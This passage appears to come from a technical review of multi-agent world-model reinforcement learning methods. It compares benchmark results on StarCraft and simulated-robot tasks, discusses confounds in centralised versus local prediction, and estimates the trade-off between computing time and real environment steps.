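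A world model's measured advantage can depend on the choice of baseline results. On 3m with 100,000 steps, Egorov and Shpilman reported 91 per cent for MAMBA and 64 for MAPPO, a lead of 27 points. Zhang and colleagues measured 86 and 84, a lead of 2. MAPPO's higher score accounts for 20 of the 25 points by which the lead shrank, so MAMBA's advantage on this map depends heavily on how well the experimenters set up the model-free method.

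The largest gaps are still convincing. On 3s_vs_4z, for example, MAPPO won no games in any of the three comparisons, while DMAWM won 96 per cent with 100,000 steps. But a lead of 5 or 10 points over another world model is smaller than the differences between tests of the same method.

### Simulated robots

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared DIMA with MAMBA, MARIE and three model-free methods on simulated robots. Each method was given 1 million real steps on Multi-Agent MuJoCo and 300,000 on Bi-DexHands, with four training runs per task. The table gives average final returns and standard deviations. The last column shows the best model-free method for each task.

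| Task | Agents | DIMA | MARIE | MAMBA | Best model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2 | 4,881 ± 756 | 4,471 ± 553 | 1,314 ± 756 | HAPPO, 1,716 ± 449 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,766 ± 450 | 1,173 ± 136 | 1,618 ± 931 | HAPPO, 1,917 ± 253 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 6,370 ± 121 | 4,045 ± 275 | 2,813 ± 1,580 | MAPPO, 3,196 ± 75 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 6,175 ± 212 | 2,380 ± 1,145 | 3,029 ± 798 | HAPPO, 3,402 ± 317 |
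| HalfCheetah | 6 | 5,643 ± 163 | 1,738 ± 1,213 | 1,848 ± 220 | HAPPO, 2,939 ± 1,113 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 3,329 ± 1,056 | 2,822 ± 997 | 124 ± 19 | HASAC, 1,135 ± 210 |
| Walker2d | 3 | 4,084 ± 357 | 604 ± 349 | 466 ± 103 | MAPPO, 1,004 ± 480 |
| Hands: open a bottle | 2 | 259.9 ± 4.1 | – | 203.8 ± 5.2 | HASAC, 210.9 ± 6.1 |
| Hands: open a door inwards | 2 | 290.4 ± 29.0 | – | 225.0 ± 79.4 | HASAC, 246.3 ± 7.0 |

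DIMA had the highest return on every task. On Multi-Agent MuJoCo, its return was 1.8 to 4.1 times that of the best model-free method. Its lead was much smaller on the simulated-hand tasks, at 23 per cent for the bottle and 18 per cent for the door.

MAMBA did not beat the best model-free method on any of these tasks, although it did on most StarCraft maps. A world model therefore does not guarantee better sample efficiency. MAMBA's world model may have been too inaccurate for these robots, or its settings may have suited StarCraft better.

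MARIE's results depended strongly on how many agents shared control of the robot. It beat the best model-free method in all three tasks with two agents, but lost to it in all four tasks with more than two. When Zhang, Li and colleagues divided Ant among four agents instead of two, MARIE's return fell by 74 per cent and DIMA's by 2 per cent. On Walker2d, going from two agents to three cut MARIE's return by 79 per cent, while DIMA's rose.

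This pattern is the best evidence in these benchmarks that predicting a joint state helps when agents share one body. But DIMA's critic, unlike MARIE's, also receives the predicted global state, so some of DIMA's advantage could come from estimating returns better as the robot is divided among more agents.

The better results that Zhang and colleagues report for MARIE in the 2025 journal version therefore agree with these results for two agents but not for three or more. Both sets of results can be right if the papers divided the robots differently or used different training budgets or model-free methods.

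Zhao and colleagues also tested SeqWM on the bottle task, but if it scored higher than DIMA, the reason could be that SeqWM's agents plan, rather than that its predictions are better.

### Why the scores do not isolate centralisation

MARIE and MAMBA both predict each agent separately, using information about the others, so MARIE's lead on 3s_vs_5z cannot come from a difference between joint and local prediction. The two systems differ in their architecture and in the inputs to their policies.

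MATWM is more decentralised than MARIE, but it also has a different critic and training schedule. It updates the world model and policies after every real step, while MARIE collects 100 or 200 steps before each update. MATWM also favours recent experience when it trains the world model. Any of these differences could make up for the information that MATWM's local predictions lack.

The amount of tuning also varies. Zhang and colleagues adjusted MARIE's imagined horizon to the map. On 2c_vs_64zg, they also gave each policy its agent's identity and last action, and removed the usual memory of five observations. Kaplowitz and colleagues used the same learning settings for MA-JEPA on every map. Map-specific settings may raise a system's score, but they make it harder to tell how much of that score comes from the model's design.

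Only two experiments on these systems come close to varying only the model's access to joint information: NashDreamer's rock-paper-scissors test, and Zhao and colleagues' comparison of joint, chained and local models on the bottle task. Both measured prediction error rather than how well agents perform after training in each model.

The ablations of MARIE, DIMA and MABL did measure performance, but none of them isolates the effect of centralisation on the final policy.

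A suitable test would train several versions of one system with the same network size, critic, imagined horizon, amount of real data and tuning effort. One version would predict from all agents' histories and actions, and another from only one agent's. Running the test on both StarCraft and a robot divided among agents would show whether MARIE's decline with more agents comes from its local predictions or from some other part of the system.

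### Small teams and predictable battles

Seven of the 13 maps in Zhang and colleagues' comparison have two or three agents, and the largest team has ten. The largest team in DIMA's experiments has six. These teams are too small to test the strongest argument for decentralised models, which is that joint models become impractical in large systems.

MATWM succeeded with a larger team in Pistonball, where 20 agents each raise or lower a piston to roll a ball along. After 50,000 steps, its median reward was 92.6, compared with 8.4 for the best model-free method. Local prediction can therefore work with 20 agents, but the MATWM paper compared no other world model on this task, so the result doesn't show whether a joint model would also work.

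StarCraft battles may also require less observation than they seem to. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2023) found that a policy whose only input is the current time step can win a non-trivial share of games on many of the original maps. Such a policy follows a fixed schedule and cannot react to the enemy. It can work because battles on the same map start from similar positions with the same units, so a sequence of actions that wins once is likely to win again.

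On a map where a policy needs little observation, a world model could do well by learning how one typical battle unfolds. High scores there are therefore only weak evidence that its predictions would be accurate in unfamiliar situations. They are also weak evidence that the elaborate local memories in MABL, DMAWM and MA-JEPA help, since the policy has little to remember.

The original maps can still be hard to learn with few real environment steps. After 400,000 steps on the corridor map, MAPPO won almost no games, while MA-JEPA won 66 per cent. But learning a good sequence of actions quickly is a different skill from responding to new circumstances.

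SMACv2 tests the second skill more directly by varying the units and their starting positions between battles. The tables' scores for MARIE, MATWM, DMAWM and MA-JEPA come from the original SMAC. On SMACv2, a local model would have to infer more about its teammates in each battle, so joint information might be more valuable, but a joint model would also need data on many more situations. Either effect could be larger, so SMACv2 is a more informative test of centralisation than more maps from the original SMAC.

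### Computing time

Comparisons at equal numbers of real environment steps favour world models because they don't count the computation used to train the model and generate imagined trajectories. Neither the MARIE paper by Zhang and colleagues nor the paper by Kaplowitz and colleagues reports how long the model-free methods took to train, but their settings give a rough idea of the difference in computation.

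In Kaplowitz and colleagues' tests, MAPPO collects 3,200 real steps, goes through them 5 or 15 times and then discards them. MARIE trains its world model on 200 batches for every 100 or 200 new steps. Each batch contains 30 recorded sequences of 5 to 15 steps. Even with the shortest sequences and 200 new steps, this comes to

200 × 30 × 5 / 200 = 150

recorded steps processed for each new one. MARIE then trains its policies on imagined trajectories. The smallest values in its settings are 400 trajectories of 5 steps for each of 4 policy updates, which adds at least 40 imagined steps per real step.

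Each of those steps also takes a lot of computation. To imagine one observation, MARIE makes 16 successive predictions with a ten-layer Transformer, whereas MAPPO's networks have layers of only 64 units. These figures suggest that MARIE does far more computing per real step than MAPPO, although they don't translate directly into hours because graphics processors can handle many trajectories at once.

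Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of real experience. Suppose a real step takes time e, and learning takes an additional time w per real step with a world model and m without one. If the two methods need N_W and N_M real steps to reach the same performance, the world model is faster overall when

N_W(e + w) < N_M(e + m)

The MATWM paper cites earlier studies suggesting that model-free methods need about 1 million steps or more to match its results on the PettingZoo games, a set that includes Pistonball. That is 20 times MATWM's budget of 50,000. With this ratio, the condition becomes

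w < 20m + 19e

If a real step takes 10 milliseconds and model-free learning takes 1 millisecond per step, the world model can take up to 210 milliseconds per step and still finish first. If a faster simulator reduces the real step to 1 millisecond, the limit falls to 39 milliseconds. Running several copies of the simulator at once, as Kaplowitz and colleagues did with eight copies for MAPPO, further reduces the average time per real step.

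In a fast simulator, a model-free method might reach the same performance sooner than a world model, despite using far more steps. But physical robots cannot run faster than real time, and each additional robot costs money, so a world model that needs a twentieth as many steps could save weeks of operation and a great deal of wear, even if it needs much more computing.

The choice of measure can reverse a result, as it did for NashDreamer in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe when imagined steps were also counted. Kaplowitz and colleagues also trained MAPPO for 1 million steps as a reference for their SMAC results. This helps show what a model-free method can do with more data, but it does not equalise computing time. Equalising it would require running both methods on the same hardware for the same number of hours, including time spent in the simulator.
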